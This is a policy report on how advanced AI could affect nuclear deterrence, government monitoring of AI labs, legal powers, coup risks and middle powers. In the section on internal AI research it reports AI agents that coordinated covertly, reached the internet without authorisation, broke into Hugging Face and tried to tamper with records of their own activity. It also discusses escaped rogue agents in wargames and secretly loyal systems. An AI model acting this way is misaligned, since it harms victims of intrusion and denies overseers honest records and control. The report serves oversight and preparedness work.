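Submarines survive mainly because they are hard to find. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Pimpale says laser satellites could find even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Both methods give only a temporary position, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine. Better AI could help these drones navigate, and the United States is already funding research into them.

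AI alone wouldn't make the sea transparent. A submarine can slow down to reduce its wake, dive deeper, or hide under cloud or ice, and its navy can send out decoys. Fearon mentions a more drastic option, which is for the United States, Russia and China to keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships couldn't reach them.

To hit a mobile launcher, the attacker needs to know its very recent position. If a satellite sees a truck ten minutes before the attacker fires, and the missile takes ten minutes to arrive, a truck driving at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 560 square kilometres. Near-continuous radar coverage and missiles that receive new coordinates in flight would shrink that area. The defender could respond with tunnels and dummy launchers. RAND's Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining the data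 from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, especially when the defender adds decoys.

#### Command systems

An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Governments can protect nuclear command systems by physically separating them from other networks (air-gapping). Submarines and mobile launchers still need radio, which an attacker might jam. Fearon thinks strong encryption and printed code tables could make false orders very hard to send. A successful attack would probably cut contact only temporarily, so the attacker would also need to destroy the weapons before the defender restored it. Governments can also give orders in advance. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government.

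Confusing the defender may be easier than taking control of its weapons. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack an early-warning system outright, but exploiting flaws that AI finds could delay a warning or make officials doubt it. That would help a surprise attack, but in a crisis officials might also mistake a faulty sensor for the start of a war.

#### Missile defence

An attacker with a good missile defence would not have to destroy every enemy warhead, because it could intercept the few that survived. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea from the 1980s that the United States is reviving in its Golden Dome programme. But interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most would be out of range of a launch at any moment. If 5% were in range, only 1,000 of 20,000 interceptors could be used. IAPS thinks dozens of warheads could survive even an attack planned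 by superintelligence. If 50 survived and the defence had a 99% chance of stopping each one, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one got through.

Cost is another obstacle. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. He argues that AI could reverse this by cutting the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile. A much richer country might accept equal costs, although its rival could add decoys for far less than the price of a missile.

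States can also evade a missile defence. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, since governments have never managed to stop drug smuggling.

### Why the sceptics could still be wrong

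Most of these countermeasures take time and money, and a state that leads in AI might outspend its rival on all of them at once. The best argument against the sceptics is Pimpale's claim that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If AI made satellites, underwater drones and interceptors cheap for only one side, each new submarine or silo could cost the defender more than the attacker would spend to counter it.

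The leader could also test much of the plan without starting a war. Its navy could follow a rival's submarines for years and count how often it lost them, although Fearon is right that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. The leader might never need to attack, because a rival that discovered drones following all its submarines might give way in a crisis. Pimpale also expects very accurate, low-yield warheads to reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make the threat easier to believe.

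An attack on people is harder to rule out. Fearon says he isn't sure what could be done if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. Weisiger doubts that any message can persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. But blackmail doesn't require persuasion, and AI that could read millions of stolen messages would find more people to blackmail.

Pimpale's argument is strongest if the leader stays ahead for many years. The United States doesn't plan to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation until 2028, and a full system would take much longer to build and would be impossible to hide. A rival six months behind would get the same cheap engineering well before the system was complete. The danger is greater if factories speed up as well as research. If fully automated factories doubled their output every two months, a six-month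 head start would give the leader eight times its rival's production.

A lead of a few months seems unlikely to give a state a decisive advantage while production still takes years, but an advantage becomes more plausible if the lead grows or robots remove that delay. Even then, military victory might not bring political control. Weisiger notes that the United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Rivals who fear such dominance could also launch a preventive attack, build more missiles, or put their missiles on higher alert.

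### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Five observations would help to show who is right:

- *Submarine tracking.* If a navy could follow its own submarines for months in all weathers, despite decoys and without help from their crews, it would have overcome one of the main obstacles to a disarming strike.
- *The cost of interception.* Tests against realistic decoys would show whether it costs less to stop a missile than to add one.
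- *The time from design to service.* If this falls as fast as design time, a short lead in research becomes a real military lead.
- *Attacks on defended networks.* AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations. Repeated success there, with damage that lasted for weeks, would support Sulmeyer's forecast of strategic cyberattacks.
- *The lag of rival models.* If it stays at a few months as research accelerates, the leader has little time to field new hardware alone. A lag that grows to several years would give it that time.

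Navies keep the results of their submarine tracking secret, so outsiders will learn most from production times and comparisons of AI models. They can use these to tell whether a state's lead is growing, but they can't rule out that one state has found a way to disarm another.

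## Whether a government would know in time and have the power to act

The most important changes in AI may happen inside a few companies, where a government might not see them in time to respond. Officials would have to notice that AI research was accelerating, decide what to do, and have the legal power and staff to do it, all while staying within the law. All five strategies rely on these abilities to some degree. An agreement to slow down requires officials who can make companies stop, while gradual adjustment can work even if officials are slow, as long as the change is slow too.

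### Why the first signs appear inside companies

A developer can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends. Before selling the model, it has to add safeguards against misuse and find enough chips to serve its customers. It may also prefer to wait, because a model that is good at AI research gives the developer an advantage until competitors can buy it. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it.

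Models can harm outsiders even if no customer can use them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were internal. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 of them security tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke in to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with records of their own activity.

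Public test results give officials only a partial view of progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the 23 recommendations by Fist and colleagues, compares two sets of results from 2026. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, higher trend in AI capability. As of August, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had shown no recent acceleration. Anthropic may have seen a real change early, or its tests may favour its own models. A government with only the published scores couldn't tell which.

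The emergence of AGI could also be "neither discrete nor observable", as CNAS puts it, so officials would have to watch several trends at once.

### Indicators that research is accelerating

Chan et al. and IFP both list data that companies could report. The table shows some of the most useful indicators, each with an innocent explanation or a source of error.

| Indicator | Possible sign of acceleration | Why it could mislead |
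|---|---|---|
| Share of research contributions produced by AI | AI starts to choose the questions as well as write the code | AI may produce many experiments of little value |
| How often people review AI's work | Reviews become rarer as tasks become longer | The tasks may have become more routine |
| Computing power spent on experiments that AI designed | It grows faster than the power spent on experiments that people designed | Bad ideas use computing power too |
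| Efficiency of algorithms | It improves faster without more staff or chips | Developers may have tuned their models to the test |
| Gap between internal and public models | It widens from one release to the next | A company may have delayed a release to add safeguards |

The indicators are more informative together. If AI's share of a company's research contributions rises from 30% to 60% in six months but the company's algorithms improve no faster than before, AI has replaced some human work without speeding up progress. If the algorithms instead start to improve twice as fast, and the company's internal model goes from two months ahead of its public one to six months ahead, officials have good reason to investigate.

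Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form to officials and outside auditors. IFP would instead have companies publish most of the information voluntarily, and would limit legal requirements to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections, and the documents that describe how a company wants its model to behave. It thinks leading developers in the United States and China already know most of the general technical data, so publishing it would reveal little to them.

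Voluntary disclosure can start sooner than mandatory disclosure, but a company can stop when the figures become awkward. METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows this weakness, since the company redacted most of the best evidence. Confidential reports to the government would protect commercial secrets better than publication, but outside researchers could not check the officials' conclusions.

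Some companies need closer scrutiny than others. Chan and colleagues suggest stronger rules for companies at the frontier of automated research, or for those whose systems exceed a meaningful threshold of research ability. A rule that applied only to frontier companies would stop covering a company once competitors overtook it, even if its system was as dangerous as before. A fixed threshold would avoid this but would cover more companies as the technology spread.

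A government also cannot learn about a rival state from domestic reports. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to form a joint organisation at a single site to track Chinese laboratories, regulators and chipmakers. The organisation's analysts would look for signs that Chinese AI posed an imminent danger or that someone was evading export controls.

### What companies must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for those internal models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act,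 which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a framework and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, so they may not cover a model used only inside an American laboratory.

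None of these laws was written to detect an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators to report. IFP says the California and New York laws require no disclosures specific to automated research, and that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. California's definition of a loss-of-control incident, for example, requires a death or bodily injury. IFP does not assess Illinois's law.

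A case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows that a government can wait more than two months for news. The access happened in June 2026, the company knew about it in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after the company did.

A 72-hour deadline, counted from the company's discovery, would have shortened the process by one to five weeks. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. The whole process took at least ten weeks. If AI progress became ten times as fast, ten weeks would bring almost two years of progress at today's pace, and each of California's quarterly summaries would cover two and a half years of such progress.

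Three federal bills would close some of the gaps. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents and require them to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would cover internal models that have shown they can greatly accelerate AI research without being prompted. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would protect employees who report security flaws, legal violations or dangers to the public.

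### How officials decided in simulated crises

Even a government with good information may not know what to do with it. In RAND's two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises, players advise the president in two turns, and the situation usually worsens in the second. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the programme's first year or so. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

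The table describes three of the scenarios. The first comes from Predd and colleagues, and the second from *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises RAND's report on the third.

| Scenario | Runs and players | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Six runs | China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months | A leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support |
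| Robot Insurgency | Four runs with 50 places, 17 of them filled by current or former US officials and the rest by analysts | An unexplained cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power kills 26 people in Los Angeles | A week later, investigators blame uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading worldwide and taking over factories |
| Cyber Surprise | Six runs with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some, former senior security officials | A Chinese AI system repairs software so quickly that American spies are losing access to Chinese networks | Cyberattacks hit American industry, banks and telecoms, and Taiwan as a typhoon approaches; the evidence points to China but isn't conclusive |

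In Two Moonshots, players often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy rules, and saw a chance to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried most about China wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's, while those who worried most about safety would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Neither group had a quick way to check whether the company had built AGI or whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic, nor did they have an established way for the government to work with the company.

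In Robot Insurgency, the best response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, players wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition, and if an AI system was acting alone, they needed Chinese help to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure were among the measures that made sense whoever was to blame.

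Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines without disconnecting everything else. They doubted that the government knew which machines were at risk or could reach the companies that ran them in time. They had no prepared channel to China for discussing a rogue AI agent, although the incident channel agreed in September 2026 could become one. Their ideas for striking back at the agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would also destroy other people's electronics.

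Many players in Cyber Surprise argued for escalating by sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. They had no reliable intelligence about what the system could do, or even about how far comparable American models had progressed. The government could more easily learn about the American models, because the companies developing them are subject to American law.

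European officials had similar problems in table-top exercises. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per exercise, and reported the results in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong one.

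Governments also need to prepare warning systems and assign responsibilities for other kinds of crisis. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants across ten runs faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* found that if China exploited American anger about AI, state and local officials might face the unrest first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

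### What exercises cannot prove

Exercises are much better at finding missing tools than at predicting decisions. If players in every run ask for a way to isolate one data centre and nobody can name one, officials have found a gap in their tools, even though the crisis was fictional. Girven says RAND's programme aims for preparedness rather than prediction.

Robot Insurgency can't show how likely an AI is to escape human control, because the exercise's designers decided in advance that its AI would escape, and deliberately emphasised that danger. All 50 players therefore had to deal with an escaped AI. They also asked for a rapid way to identify an attacker, partly because the first turn hid the attacker's identity.

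Support for escalation from six groups is weak evidence that a president would escalate. RAND invited people with relevant careers and knowledge, and in one of the four Robot Insurgency runs nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Real advisers would have worked together before, would have more than two hours, and would fear the consequences of a mistake. RAND's own analysts also took the notes and picked out the main themes.

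RAND would learn more from repeating the exercises if it changed one thing at a time. For example, half the groups could receive a reliable report on who was responsible while the other half played the original version. A large difference between their decisions would suggest that investing in attribution is worthwhile. Smith and colleagues plan to give future players some of the tools that earlier ones lacked. Exercises could also include more of the people who would have to authorise a response. In July 2026, members of two House committees played the US government in CSIS's war game.

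### Legal powers over American AI companies

The US government has considerable power over foreign buyers of AI chips, but much less over AI research at home. The table compares five ways it could intervene.

| Power | Legal basis | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | No general law for AI laboratories; the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information and inspect premises for that Act's purposes | Few officials could interpret what they found |
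| Mandatory pause | No federal law written for this purpose, so it would probably need an act of Congress | Officials must tell forbidden research from ordinary work on the same chips |
| Compute controls | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports | It gives no general power over chips already in American data centres |
| Emergency production powers | The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders first and allocate resources | Congress wrote the Act to get things made, and using it to stop research would invite a lawsuit |
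| Nationalisation | An act of Congress, with compensation under the Fifth Amendment | Researchers can resign, and the companies are extremely expensive |

Presidents have already stretched some of these powers. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the next president can end a reporting system that rests on an executive order. Congress must also renew most of the Act periodically.

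The best-known limit on seizing companies dates from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. That was very fast for a court, but it could be too slow in an intelligence explosion. A president might gain control of a decisive system before judges could rule, or a company might finish a dangerous one while its lawyers challenged an order to stop.

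Production powers would help a government get more of something. It could require an AI company to put an urgent job, such as finding flaws in the software that runs the power grid, ahead of work for its commercial customers. A pause is harder to enforce, because cutting off a data centre would also stop its ordinary work.

Chan and colleagues want governments to develop more precise tools, including ways to pause only the computing jobs that carry out automated AI research. Companies would need to agree on a procedure in advance with data-centre operators, who can identify a customer more easily than they can tell what the customer's program does. The most dangerous tests could take place on networks with no outside connection. Governments could also make further development conditional on adequate monitoring, or limit how much capability may increase in a given period. That limit would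 depend on a measure of capability that companies couldn't manipulate.

### Preparing powers before a crisis

Chan and colleagues set three priorities for governments: find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare to adapt to its effects. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears, because normal policymaking would be too slow. Adapting includes making emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control, and improving medical defences against engineered diseases.

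IFP is more cautious about new powers. It favours measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, do little to slow the spread of existing AI, and pay off even if automated research proves harmless. They should also avoid penalising careful companies and countries, or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. Its recommendations for the United States include:

- guidelines for rapid AI progress, written by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with risk thresholds and a prepared response to each
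- a joint effort by CAISI and industry to build a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify
- common standards for protecting model weights from theft, tried out first in a government facility
- more investment in defence against cyberattacks and engineered diseases
- joint work with China on guidelines for managing rapid progress, through the two countries' AI dialogue

IFP doesn't ask companies to commit to the guidelines, but it fears that a government without a plan would respond to public alarm with crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. The guidelines would give officials a better plan but not the power to carry it out.

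Congress could grant that power in advance and tie it to a trigger. The law would name the computing jobs that officials could stop, and end each order after, say, 30 days unless Congress extended it. Such a law would give a president a much stronger legal position than Truman had. A government could still use the power to slow every company except a favoured one, a danger that Chan and colleagues describe. Publishing each order and letting companies appeal quickly would make favouritism easier to detect, though some of the evidence would be secret.

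IFP thinks the government may already be able to enforce domestic limits by threatening legal action, but expects international limits to need far better verification. Without it, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down whole data centres.

### The shortage of staff and tools

CAISI is the obvious body to judge whether a company has crossed a threshold. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and thinks managing the response to fully automated research would require much more. Another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, has suggested $50–100 million.

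IFP says CAISI's independence would matter more than its size. CAISI needs a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, and the right to place its staff inside AI companies. Precedents in other industries include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. An inspector who works beside a company's engineers every day can notice a change long before it appears in a report, but may also come to share their view of what is safe. Rotating inspectors between companies would reduce that danger.

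IFP also proposes letting CAISI fund safety and security research at the companies. This would give officials influence and access, but an agency that pays for a company's safety work may hesitate to report that the work has failed. A separate agency could provide the funding instead.

Other departments have expertise that CAISI lacks. IFP would put the Commerce Department in charge of frontier AI and have CAISI advise the other departments. The National Security Agency would help companies protect their systems, the Treasury would handle risks to finance, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would handle biological risks. Clear roles would save time in a crisis like Robot Insurgency, where banks, power companies and the armed forces would all need instructions at once.

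Officials also need AI tools of their own. Suppose a company updates its internal model every eight weeks, and government testers need six weeks to evaluate each version. The testers finish before the next update. But if AI research speeds up and updates arrive every two weeks, the company will have replaced the model three times by the time the testers report on it. Hiring more people would help them test several versions at once, but each test would still take six weeks. Testers who could use AI to run experiments and search the results might finish in days.

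*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommended expanding the government's pool of AI expertise and access. Chan and colleagues want governments to find safe ways to use AI in making policy. But the best tools come from the companies under examination. If officials use a company's model to analyse that company's data, a flaw in the model could hide the evidence they are looking for. To catch such flaws, officials could compare results from several developers' models and have people check a sample.

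Dependence on companies could become a political problem as well as a technical one. In the 26 games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture the political process. The report recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier systems themselves and plan how to deal with dominant companies, with options ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention.

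### Ruling without the cooperation of officials and soldiers

A government strong enough to control AI companies might also be able to use their systems against its own citizens. Rulers have always needed police officers to make arrests, clerks to process tax records, and soldiers to fire on crowds. If enough of them refuse, an unlawful order fails.

Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the cooperation a leader needs to seize or consolidate power. They cite a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. The group might be officials, or company executives with secret access to a system far better than anyone else's. It could use AI to monitor opponents, write propaganda tailored to each voter, run government offices during a strike and control armed drones.

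An illegal plan is easier to keep secret when fewer people must help with it. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance of exposing the plan in advance. If it needs 1,000 people, it will almost certainly be exposed. If AI does most of the work and only 50 people are needed, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 60%, and with ten people it is about 90%. The real odds would differ because conspirators choose loyal helpers and one person's refusal can encourage others, but automation would still weaken the check that comes from needing many people's help.

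This can happen without AI replacing everyone, because a leader who can automate surveillance and the payment of salaries may need only a small loyal force for the rest. It would take longer in a country whose police and army still depend on people and equipment that AI can't control. The danger therefore grows as agencies adopt AI, even when they do so for good reasons, such as keeping up with AI companies.

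One proposed safeguard is to require government AI systems to follow the law. Such a system would refuse to plan the arrest of opposition politicians without legal grounds, as a conscientious official would. This safeguard would work best against clear violations, and less well when a leader had changed the law or declared an emergency and the courts hadn't yet ruled. The people in charge of the system might also retrain it to obey them. Outsiders would need to check regularly that the approved version was still in use and that nobody had trained it to be secretly loyal to a person or company.

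Chan and colleagues also suggest telling the public how government AI systems are supposed to behave. Journalists and courts could then compare what a system does with its published instructions. This would help with a welfare system that makes thousands of visible decisions, but much less with secret military systems, which judges or members of Congress with security clearances would have to check.

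Another safeguard is to give the other branches of government capable AI as well. If only the executive has a system that can search millions of documents, Congress and the courts cannot examine its decisions at the same speed. Chan and colleagues propose buying AI tools that strengthen checks between the branches, and giving citizens and civil society timely access to systems that can detect, document and contest abuses. Wider access to powerful AI also helps criminals, so the strongest cyber and biological capabilities would need tighter limits than budget-auditing tools. The other branches would need more than one supplier, because a company allied with the president could cut off their access.

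Legal protection for whistleblowers is cheaper and could start sooner. California's law protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger, and the federal bill would extend protection nationwide. But a laboratory or ministry that hands most of its work to AI will have fewer employees who could notice and report an abuse. Governments would therefore have to keep some people in positions where they can see important decisions and refuse to carry them out.

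## What governments without their own frontier AI can do

Nearly every frontier developer is under the jurisdiction of the United States or China. Other governments can't place inspectors at these companies or order them to pause, so AGI would reach them as a foreign product. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still has some say over how companies deploy their models because of its market, regional influence or rules. Japan and Canada fit that description, while most low-income countries have much less bargaining power.

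### Access, exposure and income

In mid-2026 Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until officials lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anton Leicht, in *The Moonshot* (2026), thought officials had acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies. A country can therefore lose access even if it has no dispute with the US government.

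A government without its own frontier AI can also be harmed by models it can't use. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack, though investigators didn't yet know who was behind it. The best defensive tools may also be abroad. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says that Anthropic initially released Mythos to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and to over 40 other organisations that it didn't name, so that they could secure their own systems.

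A country also loses taxable income when a foreign AI supplier replaces local workers, but trying to recover it carries a risk. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a tax dispute.

### The gap in compute and models

| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI computing clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
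| Notable AI models released in 2025 (South Korean government, cited by Brookings) | 59 | 35 | South Korea: 8 |
| Assumed ownership of AI compute in 2031 (Europe 2031) | Just under 70% | 15% | Europe: 5%; rest: 11% |

Epoch AI sorts clusters by country, but ownership matters more for access, because American law also applies to an American company's data centre in Frankfurt. Five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The last row comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects that Europe will remain far behind even after it builds many more data centres.

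The number of models is a poor measure of their quality. A fair comparison would test the newest model from Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer, against the leading American and Chinese models on the same version of the same benchmark. Mistral's business is already under some strain. Brookings reports that the company has expanded into renting out computing capacity and hosting other companies' models, and that it relies increasingly on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

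How much the gap matters depends on the "frontier premium", Winter-Levy and his co-authors' term for the difference between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the premium is small, a government can use free models and concentrate on adoption. ORF Middle East judges that open Chinese models are already good enough for most business uses. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* similarly argues for using near-frontier models in factories, hospitals and shipyards. That is sound advice for the economy but less reassuring about security, where a defender may need to match the attacker's AI systems.

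### Alliance in return for guaranteed access

The quickest strategy is to join a leading power's camp. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Membership can help signatories resist Chinese pressure over minerals and chips, but it may restrict their other partnerships. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter. According to Brookings, the letter says countries can't combine their commitment to Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a joint European and Japanese project.

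An ally has more leverage if it offers something the leader lacks. Britain offers testing through AISI, which received early access to Mythos. AISI's annual budget is about eight times its American counterpart's, which is roughly $10 million, and the autumn 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million. The biosecurity programme in the same Budget gets up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). This influence is cheap, but it depends on companies continuing to submit their models and on Washington letting them.

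Gulf states offer money and sites for data centres. Their sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026). The bargain is weak, the paper explains, because whoever has legal authority over a company controls its model wherever it runs. Hosting data centres also makes a country a target. Gupta's *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026.

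A government could ask for a copy of the model's weights to keep at home, so that a foreign order couldn't switch it off. But if open models trail the best ones by six months, a free model will match the copy half a year later, and the government will have to negotiate for the next one. Guarantees of access are also most likely to fail when a government needs them most. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a great power that expects AI to decide wars will guard its systems from third countries as well as from its rival.

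### A national or pooled frontier project

Most sovereign AI programmes are far too small to reach the frontier. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. Brookings puts the public money at up to €10 billion, with at least €20 billion expected from private investors. The total is about 5% of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. Britain gave its Sovereign AI programme £140 million in the autumn Budget.

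South Korea and Japan have clearer plans. South Korea makes domestic consortia compete for public support in its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. Four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models, but Brookings still ranks them below the best American and Chinese systems. Japan's Noetra, which has 44 investors, is building models for robots, factories and transport, where Japanese manufacturers have data that others can't easily copy. Noetra plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still interfere with its hardware.

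A serious attempt to build frontier AI would cost roughly $500 billion, according to Reed's summary of a podcast with Leicht. Leicht thinks the most likely members of a coalition to attempt it are the EU, Canada and Australia, whose combined economies produce about $25 trillion a year. Spread over four years, the project would cost them about 0.5% of their output annually, which they could afford if they considered it vital to national survival. They would also need researchers, electricity and chips, some of which would have to come from the country they were trying not to depend on.

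Politics could end the project sooner than cost would. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. He also expects Washington to tempt individual members away with data centres and exemptions from export controls. He proposes that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, so that they would gain little by leaving. Voters would have to accept that commitment before the project had produced anything.

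Supporters of pooling often cite Airbus, the European aircraft maker. A commentary in Taipei Times (2025) called for an "Airbus for AI". Governments created a lasting competitor to Boeing by pooling their resources, but Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003, over three decades after its founding. A pooled AI project would have much less time if AGI arrived within a few years. Pooling makes more sense as insurance against a long period in which the best models stay expensive and closed.

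### Control of a scarce input

Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider leverage over the supply chain valuable in almost every future, and most valuable when progress is fast and the frontier premium is large. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as well as wafers, specialised materials and fast memory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. These positions took decades of investment to build, so other countries can't acquire them quickly. Vietnam has a more modest plan to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge.

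An embargo would hurt the leaders slowly, whereas a leader can cut off access to a model in a day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if new chips stopped arriving, the leaders would have less than a third of the compute they had expected twelve months later, but their existing chips would keep working. In practice the delay would be longer, because chip factories could keep using the lithography machines they already had.

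The supplier would also lose its best customers and invite retaliation. US export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, and Brookings says Washington could make further threats, such as imposing licence conditions on advanced chips or applying pressure through military alliances. Brookings therefore advises against using these inputs as weapons. Forethought considers much harsher threats, in which middle powers would sell chips and equipment to China instead of the United States, or demand the ability to shut down American data centres. It accepts that such threats are well outside normal politics today. Only a government prepared to lose American protection could make them believably.

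A government also loses its leverage if a foreign company buys the firm that provides it. In November 2026, Britain's Sovereign AI fund invested in the chip designer Fractile in a funding round worth more than £500 million, alongside CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company. Chatham House recommends that governments identify one or two niches where they are strong, give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers of strategic AI assets, and trade their specialised capabilities for long-term access to models or compute.

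Energy and data give a country less bargaining power than lithography because more countries can supply them. Factory data could be an exception if companies use it to train shared models without the raw data leaving the plant. Brookings thinks middle powers should concentrate on power grids, hospitals, railways and ports, where buyers care who controls the system. Middle powers would struggle to compete with China on price, since it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

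### Joint bargaining over safety and benefits

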